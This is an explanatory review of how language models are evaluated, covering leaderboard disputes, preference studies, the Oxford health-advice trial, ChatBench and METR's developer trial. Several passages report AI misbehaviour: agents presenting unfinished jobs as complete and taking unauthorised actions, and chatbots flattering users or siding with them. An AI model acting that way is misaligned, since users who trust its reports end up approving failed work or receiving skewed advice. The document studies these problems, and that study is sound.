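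LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an LLM judge, so the result does not establish a gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with those from human votes. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to give preferred answers to Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable, but it doesn't show how many points the model would gain from human votes. Fresh prompts protect against this less than one might expect, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

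Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began their inquiry after noticing that Arena showed their model less often than proprietary ones. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Part of the dispute was about how to classify open models. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The audit counts fully open-source and open-weight models separately, and its two shares add up to 38.6%.

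The audit made five recommendations. The rules in force in late October 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, meet some of them.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: companies get results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit: several variants allowed if Arena has capacity |
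| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportion | No such quota |
| Choose pairings to reduce uncertainty rather than favour large companies | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments; scores are reweighted |
| List every retired model | Adopted for models retired from voting |

Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If it collected those votes before the model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. To have a score published at an early release on Arena, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. These rules deal with lucky scores and a repeat of the Llama 4 affair, but they still let a company test many variants privately to find the one voters like best.

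Specialists use such leaderboards despite these doubts. All eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed benchmarks, though they treated leaderboards as rough guides.

### HUMAINE and the question of who votes

Arena's voters are whoever visits the site. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards software developers. In a sample of 33,000 conversations they mention, dozens of prompts were about *Star Trek* and none were about Chaucer. A ranking based on these voters' preferences may not suit a company whose customers are mostly pensioners.

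HUMAINE is a preference leaderboard with recruited voters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report its results in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, based on 23,404 people in the US and UK who compared 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid participants and supplied those in this study. Prolific would benefit if AI developers decided they needed carefully recruited voters.

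The researchers recruited from 22 demographic strata, defined by country and age, ethnicity or political affiliation. A person could belong to several, such as young Americans and Democrats. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same text repeatedly, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings.

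Each participant then compared the models on five dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the model handled the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

The statistical model extends Bradley-Terry by allowing for ties and adding an adjustment to each AI model's rating for each demographic group. Petrova and colleagues then weighted the groups to match the census, so that a group they had deliberately oversampled would not count too much in the overall ranking.

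Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, but many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. At the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 13th on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks.

Voters' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

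Some of this movement must be chance. Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each of the 28 models appeared only about 130 to 190 times per stratum, and models with nearly equal ratings change places easily. But chance would also have moved model ranks across ethnic and political groups, and those shifted only about half as much. The difference between age groups is therefore probably real, although 2.8 places may exaggerate it.

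The share of ties varied even more. Ties made up 10% of the votes for overall winner and 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Collecting 1,060 decisive votes therefore takes about 1,180 comparisons for the overall winner and over 3,000 for trust and safety. There were probably so many ties on trust and safety because the conversations seldom tested them. More than seven in ten were requests for information, and participants had little reason to raise anything dangerous. The models may also have been equally trustworthy, though this is less likely. A leaderboard of open conversations is therefore a poor way to find out which model is safest, however many people vote. Petrova and colleagues recommend special scenarios for this purpose.

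HUMAINE captures more context than Arena but costs more to maintain. Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 15 minutes per comparison, so each comparison cost £2.25. Ranking the 28 models took about 24,000 comparisons, which puts participant pay alone at roughly £54,000. Adding one model with an average number of comparisons would cost a little under £4,000, before any fees or staff time. A developer could afford this for a major release, but not for every small change to a model. The study also covers only two countries, text conversations and a single sitting.

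### Can benchmarks predict the votes?

If benchmark scores predicted preferences, developers could save most of this money. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, which made the models. They ran 160 benchmarks and paid 2,104 people to compare each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5. The comparisons covered more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations, and at least three people rated each one on a scale from 1 to 7.

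Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. Popular tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge were among the best predictors. The researchers fitted a formula to the scores of three of the four models and used it to predict how people would rate the fourth. The predictions were generally close.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because four models from one family provide only four data points. Larger versions tend to do better at most things, so almost any two measures that improve with size will correlate. Two unrelated measures will also put four models in the same order one time in 24 by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues compared 160 benchmarks with 55 human scores, so even unrelated scores would produce more than 350 perfect matches among the 8,800 pairs. They warn against reading too much into the predictions. Their results support using benchmarks to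 choose between sizes of the same model, but do not establish that benchmarks can predict preferences between models from different companies, where style and training vary much more. Gemini's two very different ranks are another reason for caution.

Benchmark scores correlated negatively with human ratings for safety and for prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, so models with higher scores tended to get worse ratings. More capable models may be easier to lead into bad behaviour, or the tests may be poor. In either case, a developer who relied on the general pattern would have expected safety to improve as scores rose, but people rated it worse. Ratings of help with language tasks and of answers to open questions barely correlated with most benchmarks.

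### Preference and benefit

Predicting votes, even perfectly, is useful only if people vote for what helps them. In July 2026, Arena itself published the largest test of one part of this, a check of more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons. Software extracted the claims that could be looked up, and AI agents searched the web and estimated the probability that each was true. About 87% of the claims in the text comparisons were correct.

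Ratings from votes had only a weak positive correlation with factual accuracy. When Arena gave accuracy more weight, most of the top models lost points. Almost every company's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. One reason for the weak correlation is that a long answer full of facts looks thorough, and voters rarely check the facts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) likewise argues that preference rankings in general reward answers that seem helpful and do little to push models to be correct, honest or safe.

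Accuracy alone does not make a model useful, since a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims. Arena therefore offers a combined ranking in which accuracy counts for 25% and votes for 75%. The accuracy check also counts a wrong date the same as a wrong dose of medicine, and it relies on AI agents that can make mistakes.

Experiments that measure people's performance provide more direct evidence. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied people who made decisions with advice from an AI system that explained its advice. Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict what the system will decide, one of the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim place on their middle level. Neither the results on this task nor people's ratings of how much they trusted and liked the system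 predicted how well people did when they made the decisions themselves. The study concerned explanations rather than chatbots, but it undermines the assumption behind any preference leaderboard that people can tell which system helps them.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers' preferences reflect how much a model helps them. The researchers had 243 people solve coding problems with help from one of seven language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat. Preference measures, such as how often people accepted a suggestion, did not track how productive they were. Benchmark scores, which are measured without users, were a better guide. Programmers worked faster with models that scored higher, although a large gap in scores did not bring an equally large gain in productivity. The study covered only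 seven models and short problems, so the result may not extend to months of work on a large program, where a programmer has time to discover which suggestions were bad.

Training a model on approval can widen the gap, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Pairwise votes also become less practical as tasks get longer, since few people will read two versions of a day's work to choose between them. Arena has given up such votes for its ranking of AI agents. Instead, it randomly assigns a model to each session and records outcomes such as whether users mark the task as successful, whether they praise the work or complain about it, and whether the agent handles corrections well. It recorded 160,480 tasks in one week.

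Random assignment makes these comparisons fairer, and the users are doing tasks they chose. But several of the measures depend on users noticing when something is wrong. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the job as finished. A user who doesn't notice may press the approve button, and the failure counts as a success. In October 2026 Arena added a separate index for such problems, including deceptive claims of completion and actions the user had not authorised.

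## The same tasks with and without a user

People's preferences are a poor guide to how much a model helps them, so researchers have to measure the help itself. The most direct way is to give the same task, with a known answer, to the model alone and to people who can consult it. The model's result is the AI-alone score, and the people's result is the user-with-AI score. Because the task is the same, a gap between the two scores mostly reflects the effect of having a person consult the model and then answer.

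Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) argued for such comparisons in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, which introduced a framework called HALIE. In one of the five types of task they studied, people answered questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU with a language model's help. But the study used only 30 of these questions, too few to show how the effect varies between subject areas.

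### ChatBench: exam questions in conversation

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) expanded the design to 396 MMLU questions on elementary, high school and college mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They removed questions with faulty answer keys, then recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Workers had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. They earned $5, plus ten cents for each correct answer. Together with two pilots, the study produced 7,336 conversations.

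The researchers randomly assigned workers to two conditions. In the answer-first condition, people tried each question on their own before opening the chat, which allowed a comparison of the same person's answers with and without help. In the direct-to-AI condition, people could ask the chatbot right away, which is probably closer to what they do at home.

Many leaderboards test the AI alone by making it reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through a problem. On one such leaderboard, HELM, GPT-4o scored only 48% on MMLU's high school mathematics. Chang and colleagues ran this letter-only test and a free-text version, in which the model could answer in any form and a program extracted its choice. They collected 50 answers per question from each model with each method.

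Across the ten combinations of model and subject, the letter-only score differed from the user-with-AI score by an average of 21 percentage points, and the free-text score differed from it by 10. More than half of the apparent effect of adding a person therefore came from testing the model in an unrealistic way, which a tester could fix without recruiting anybody. The remaining 10-point difference is still large compared with the gaps between neighbouring models on most leaderboards.

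Scores on individual questions matched less well. The correlation between free-text accuracy and user-with-AI accuracy was about 0.45. Each question had only a handful of human answers, so chance would have lowered the correlation somewhat, but Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with the model had matched the model's accuracy. When they tried to predict how much each question's score would improve when people got help, the correlation was only about 0.26. A developer could not have used the AI-alone results to tell which questions people would still get wrong.

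GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank when people used the models. The lead averaged 25 points without users, but fell to 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. A company choosing between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone might decide differently after seeing the smaller gap.

### How people lose and rescue answers

Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes: the person enters the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. In the rest, people might ask about one step, leave out a number or add an idea of their own. These changes could hurt or help, and their net effect differed between the models.

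| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people with the model did worse than the model alone | 57% | 39% |
| Questions on which they did better | 15% | 44% |
| **When the model alone was always right but the person was wrong:** | | |
| the model had given the person the right answer | 36% | 23% |
| the model had given a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| the model had given no clear answer | 43% | 34% |

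The lower half of the table covers questions that the model answered correctly in all 50 of its solo attempts. When people got one of these wrong, the model had usually never given them the right answer, often because they had asked a related but different question or left out something a mathematics problem needed. Another copy of GPT-4o sorted these conversations, so the percentages are approximate.

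People also correctly answered some questions that the model alone got right less than a tenth of the time. In nearly half of these cases, the model gave the correct answer in conversation, so the person's wording had led it to an answer that the original question rarely produced. In others, the person noticed the model's mistake and chose a different option. This happened more with Llama, which made more mistakes. The gap between the models narrowed when people used them, partly because GPT-4o lost more accuracy through vague questions and Llama gained more from people's corrections.

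The chatbots helped on balance. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who gets half the questions right alone would end up with 72%, and only someone who gets more than about 84% right alone would score lower after using the chatbot. The rates surely vary with a person's skill, though. Some of the gain may also come from a second attempt, since a person who drops a wrong answer and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time. The answer-first condition had no group that tried again without a chatbot, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the second attempt alone.

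### The Oxford health-advice trial

The Oxford trial of health advice, by Bean and colleagues, replaced exam questions with situations that people might face at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a sudden severe headache, gallstones and a common cold. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what to mention.

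The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Most people completed two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave each model each full scenario, with the same two questions, 60 times.

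| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions named per participant response (95% interval for the average) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

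Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. In a hundred typical cases, the models would name a relevant condition in about 95 when working alone and in about 69 when talking with a user, and the user would report one in fewer than 35. The larger drop was between the chatbot mentioning a relevant condition and the user reporting one.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. Command R+ is an example of how poorly the earlier steps predict the outcome. It was the weakest of the three models when tested alone and mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, but its users named the fewest. The margins of error overlap for some of these comparisons.

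Part of the drop may come from the scoring rule, which doesn't penalize wrong guesses. A model that lists five possibilities has more chances to match the doctors' list than a person who names one. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the chatbots had mentioned 2.21 per conversation. But participants were also bad at choosing among the suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the participants reported, so picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have done almost as well.

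The gap between models and users was smaller for choosing a course of action. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases, and chatbot users in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That fits the results for naming conditions much better than those for deciding what to do, because a model that picks the right level of care little more than half the time would often mislead even a user who described everything perfectly. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI, suggested that models choose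 poorly partly because they learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, and much less from the judgements doctors make in practice.

Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with its users' results on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated users, who did better than the real ones and whose results predicted the real users' results poorly.

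Asking participants for their opinions would not have revealed the problem either. Those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though the control group had been better at naming conditions.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of these, the participant supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario mentioned stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to raise anything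 else.

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. Andrew Bean, the lead author of the Oxford trial, argued in The Star that chatbots should do the same rather than leave users to compose the perfect question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) goes further, arguing that medical tests begin only after somebody has turned the patient's experience into a well-formed problem. The trial's AI-alone condition has this weakness, because the model received a complete case history written by doctors.

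The models also made mistakes. In some conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two conversations, the model focused its reply on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American telephone number and then told them to call the Australian emergency line.

In the most alarming example, two people were given a scenario describing bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It advised the other to rest in a dark room and take painkillers. The second person had left out an important clue, but the symptoms they did report can also be signs of meningitis, and a safe adviser would have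 asked how the headache began before recommending rest.

Some users recovered from errors. One participant with a kidney-stone scenario saw that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. Another held back some symptoms and later used them to check the model's suggestions. Others relied on weaker signals, including one who explained their choice by saying that the AI had seemed confident. These examples come from thirty conversations, which are too few to show how often each behavior occurs.

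### Were the models too old?

Participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024. The researchers submitted their paper in May 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it on 9 February 2026. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with newer models. Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, objected that the study covered only three models, all old, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, said that current models were significantly better at health questions and made fewer serious mistakes.

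The objection is strong against anyone who quotes the 34.5% as a fact about today's ChatGPT, but weaker against the trial's explanation of the failure. Given the full scenario, the three models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so greater medical knowledge could raise that figure by at most about five points. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether users would benefit or the gap would just grow.

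OpenAI's more relevant claim was that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely as the earlier version to ask a follow-up question. This addresses one of the failures directly, because better questions could bring out the missing symptoms. Better questions would help less with the larger loss, which occurred after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, unless the answers also let the model shorten and rank its list. Counting questions also does not measure whether users make better decisions, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's internal data. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, made a similar point in her reply to Axios, saying that without independent research, the only checks on these systems are the companies' own.

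As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models and real participants. Participant pay is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the original trial paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total. That total leaves out the doctors' and researchers' time.

Several studies are similar but do not replicate it. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's newer product for medical questions. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that this test forced the system to choose a lettered answer and prevented it from asking questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five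 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in exam style and as messages a patient might write, and attributed the failures to the format.

ChatBench found a similar effect of format, so the criticism is plausible. But neither study of triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) involved people who had to choose what to type and then act on the reply. A researcher who writes a patient-style message still chooses which symptoms to include. The newer evidence therefore neither confirms nor overturns the main result of the Oxford trial.

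*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) included real users, offering 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app help preparing for a medical appointment. The study randomly assigned them to a chatbot with minimal instructions or to one of two versions of an agent that led them through a structured preparation. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about as safe. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

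These results support the idea that a system that guides the conversation can make up for what people leave out. But the study compared kinds of AI help, so it could not test the Oxford finding that people did better without a chatbot. Participants also reported how prepared they felt straight after the conversation, before any appointment could show whether they were prepared.

### The same prompt in a real account

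People in the Oxford trial typed into the researchers' own chat window, which sent their messages to the models through an API, the channel that lets programs send text to a model directly. Benchmarks nearly always use the API too. The ChatGPT website, which the trial did not use, may add hidden instructions, search the web or use saved information about the user. The same question can therefore get a different result when a person asks it from their own account.

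*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared models' replies to the same 13 prompts with and without a user. In the United States, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users logged in, pasted in the prompts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent each prompt, with no history, to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

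Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies, and on all nine, replies in users' own accounts were more varied than replies through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API replies but only 35% of replies in users' accounts. The extra variety need not be a fault, since a good recommendation should depend on who is asking. But a tester who uses the API will see a narrower range of behaviour than the public does.

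The other four prompts were benchmark questions with right answers, two from MMLU and two about ethics. On the MMLU questions, people's accounts again produced a wider spread of answers, and one question drew all four options. But Wang, Ho and Koyejo had deliberately picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the result does not show how much personalisation lowers accuracy in general. To gauge the effect on a whole benchmark, they gave the models invented users' histories or profiles before asking 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied between the invented users by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

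The study also could not separate the variety due to personal history from the variety due to the website itself. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, came closer to doing so by switching personalisation off. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat website. They opened a new chat for every question and submitted each pair of prompts within seconds of each other.

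Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the API than on the website, and higher for every system. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash in its slower "thinking" mode to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The largest difference on any one test was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a sycophancy test that measures whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. The model was more sycophantic on the website, which is the version ordinary users would use.

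Rankings carried over only partly, with an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. A buyer can therefore trust a large lead measured through the API more than a small one.

The researchers could not find the cause. When they added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions to the API prompts, the models became about as inconsistent as on the websites, but the accuracy gap barely changed. The companies may also run slightly different models in the two places, which outsiders cannot check. Whatever the cause, some of the difference between an AI-alone score and what users experience arises before the user does anything. Wang, Baumann and colleagues needed no participants to measure it, so testers could repeat the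 check for each new release, although some companies' terms of service restrict the automated browsing it requires.

### Do people and AI do better together?

ChatBench and the Oxford trial seem to give different answers about whether chatbots help, in large part because they compared chatbots with different things. People in ChatBench's unaided condition had only their own knowledge, while the Oxford control group could search the web. A chatbot can easily be more helpful than no tool at all but no more helpful than a search engine. For health advice, the comparison with web search is more useful because almost everyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine.

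*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to fall short of the better one on decision tasks, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone, and when the AI outperformed people, it did worse than the AI alone.

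GPT-4o's mathematics results in ChatBench fit this pattern, since people who used it scored between their own unaided level and the model's. Two medical studies that Bean and colleagues cite also fit. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In the other, doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. Even trained professionals evidently don't always know when to accept a machine's advice.

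Results varied widely around the average, and most of the 106 experiments tested older systems that offered a prediction for a person to accept or reject. People cannot question such a system or give it more information, as they can with a chatbot. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence that a strong AI-alone score does not guarantee a strong team, but it is weaker evidence of how large the shortfall will be with a current model.

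If an AI system does better alone than with a user, it is reasonable to let it answer a multiple-choice question alone. But it can't work alone when someone is deciding whether to call an ambulance, because the model has only the information that person reports, and the person has to act on the advice. For such a task, the AI-alone score describes a situation that will never occur, and a better target is how well people manage with the best help they already have.

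### What assigned tasks leave out

To hold a task fixed, researchers have to choose it, which limits what the comparison can show. Participants in the Oxford trial read about an illness they did not have. Someone in real pain can press on the sore spot and notice whether it gets worse, so they may be able to tell a chatbot more than any written scenario contains. They may also be frightened and misread the reply. Ethan Goh, who evaluates medical AI at Stanford, said in The Star that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented case. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed on these.

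Motivation differs as well. Workers in ChatBench earned ten cents for each right answer, then went on to the next question. Chang and colleagues added the bonus to encourage effort, but accept that people might behave differently with a question they cared about. In both studies people had to use the chatbot, or at least send it one message, so the results can't show who would have chosen to use it, or when. In ordinary life, someone who finds chatbots unhelpful stops using them, and someone who trusts them too much may ask about everything.

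Fixed tasks also need answers that a researcher can mark. ChatBench uses only multiple-choice questions, and the tasks in the Oxford trial are to decide what is wrong and where to go for care. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health-related conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or condition. We can learn little from the Oxford trial about the rest, such as requests to explain a general medical topic.

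Both experiments also ended within a single sitting, so they could not measure how people's use of a chatbot changes with experience. Someone who gets poor advice may describe their symptoms more fully the next time, or learn to check the chatbot's suggestions elsewhere. Another person may grow careless after a run of good answers. The participants worked on either two scenarios or nine questions chosen for them, without the habits, records and colleagues they would have at home or at work.

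## Situated studies of people doing their own work

People in a situated study bring their own tasks, unlike the participants in the Oxford trial. They use the system however they like, alongside their other software, and they or their colleagues decide whether the result is good enough. A programmer fixing a bug in a project she has maintained for years knows things about it that nobody has written down, and so does the colleague who will check her work.

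Researchers give up some control when they study people doing their own work. They can't mark everyone against one answer key, and they can't ask somebody to fix the same bug twice, once with AI and once without. They can still randomise which tasks a person may use AI for, have experts grade the results, or watch people work.

### Judging a system when it is needed

Doshi-Velez and Glassman go furthest in letting users set the standard of quality, an approach they call contextual evaluation. Their argument starts from how widely people use language models. Older summarising software handled one kind of text, such as news articles, so its makers could set aside some articles with human-written summaries, test the software on those, and expect similar results on similar articles. People now give a single language model court documents, course feedback, meeting transcripts and patient records,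 and may have no human-written summaries to compare its output with.

Familiar software already leaves some checking to the user. An email program labels a message as possible spam and lets the reader decide. A search engine corrects a misspelled query, displays the correction and offers the original spelling. The designers of both assumed the software would sometimes be wrong, so they made its mistakes easy to notice and undo.

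To help readers catch omissions from a summary, Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest adding a second summary of everything the first left out, or sorting the omitted passages into groups that a reader can check quickly. Both remedies rely on software that may misjudge what matters to the reader. Omissions are harder to catch when someone asks for ideas, such as ways to spend a town's budget, because there is no source document to compare the list with. The software can only group its suggestions and point out which kinds are missing. Doshi-Velez and Glassman make an exception for narrow, repetitive uses. With enough testing, a hospital department could come to trust a tool that summarises only its own clinical notes.

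Contextual evaluation works only if users judge correctly. A programmer can usually tell whether code does what she wanted, but she will find it much harder to judge whether the AI saved her time, because she never sees how long the job would have taken without it.

### METR's trial with open-source developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' beliefs about time savings with their actual working times. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

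Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, the developer could choose any tool, or none if it seemed unlikely to help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, the developer could use a search engine but no generative AI. Developers typically recorded their screens, reported their own working time and submitted the finished code to the project, where another developer usually reviewed it.

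Defining each job before randomly assigning it to a condition avoids a weakness of earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, by writing longer code or encouraging people to split one job into several. Randomising jobs instead of people also puts the same developers in both conditions, so differences in skill matter less.

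The researchers measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. Those with AI allowed took 34% longer in the raw averages, but they were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

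The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Their work actually took about 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 specialists in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 in machine learning predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a reasonable idea of which jobs would be long. They misjudged only how AI would change those times. They were free not to use the tools, so permission to use AI should not have slowed down anyone who knew when it would help. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, and a person might accept a slower job for that reason. But people who think they saved a fifth of their time did not knowingly choose to work more slowly.

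### Where the time went

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds, and analysed 84 hours of recordings covering 74 tasks. When AI was available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results, and were idle slightly more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

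Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- developers expected too much of AI
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI's output was unreliable
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects

The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew well, which fits the second explanation. The researchers found evidence against six others, including widespread cheating and the use of outdated models, and reached no conclusion about the remaining ten. They treat these findings as suggestive because the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

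A coding benchmark would have missed most of these problems. In preliminary tests on the same projects, AI agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only runs the code would count such a solution as a success, but the project's maintainers would send it back. METR concluded in an August 2025 research note that code with good automatic scores is often not ready for use.

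Experiments with assigned tasks can also overstate how much AI helps people in their own work. Becker and colleagues cite one in which programmers using AI built a basic web server 56% faster. The task required no knowledge of an existing project, and the model's training data probably contained many similar servers.

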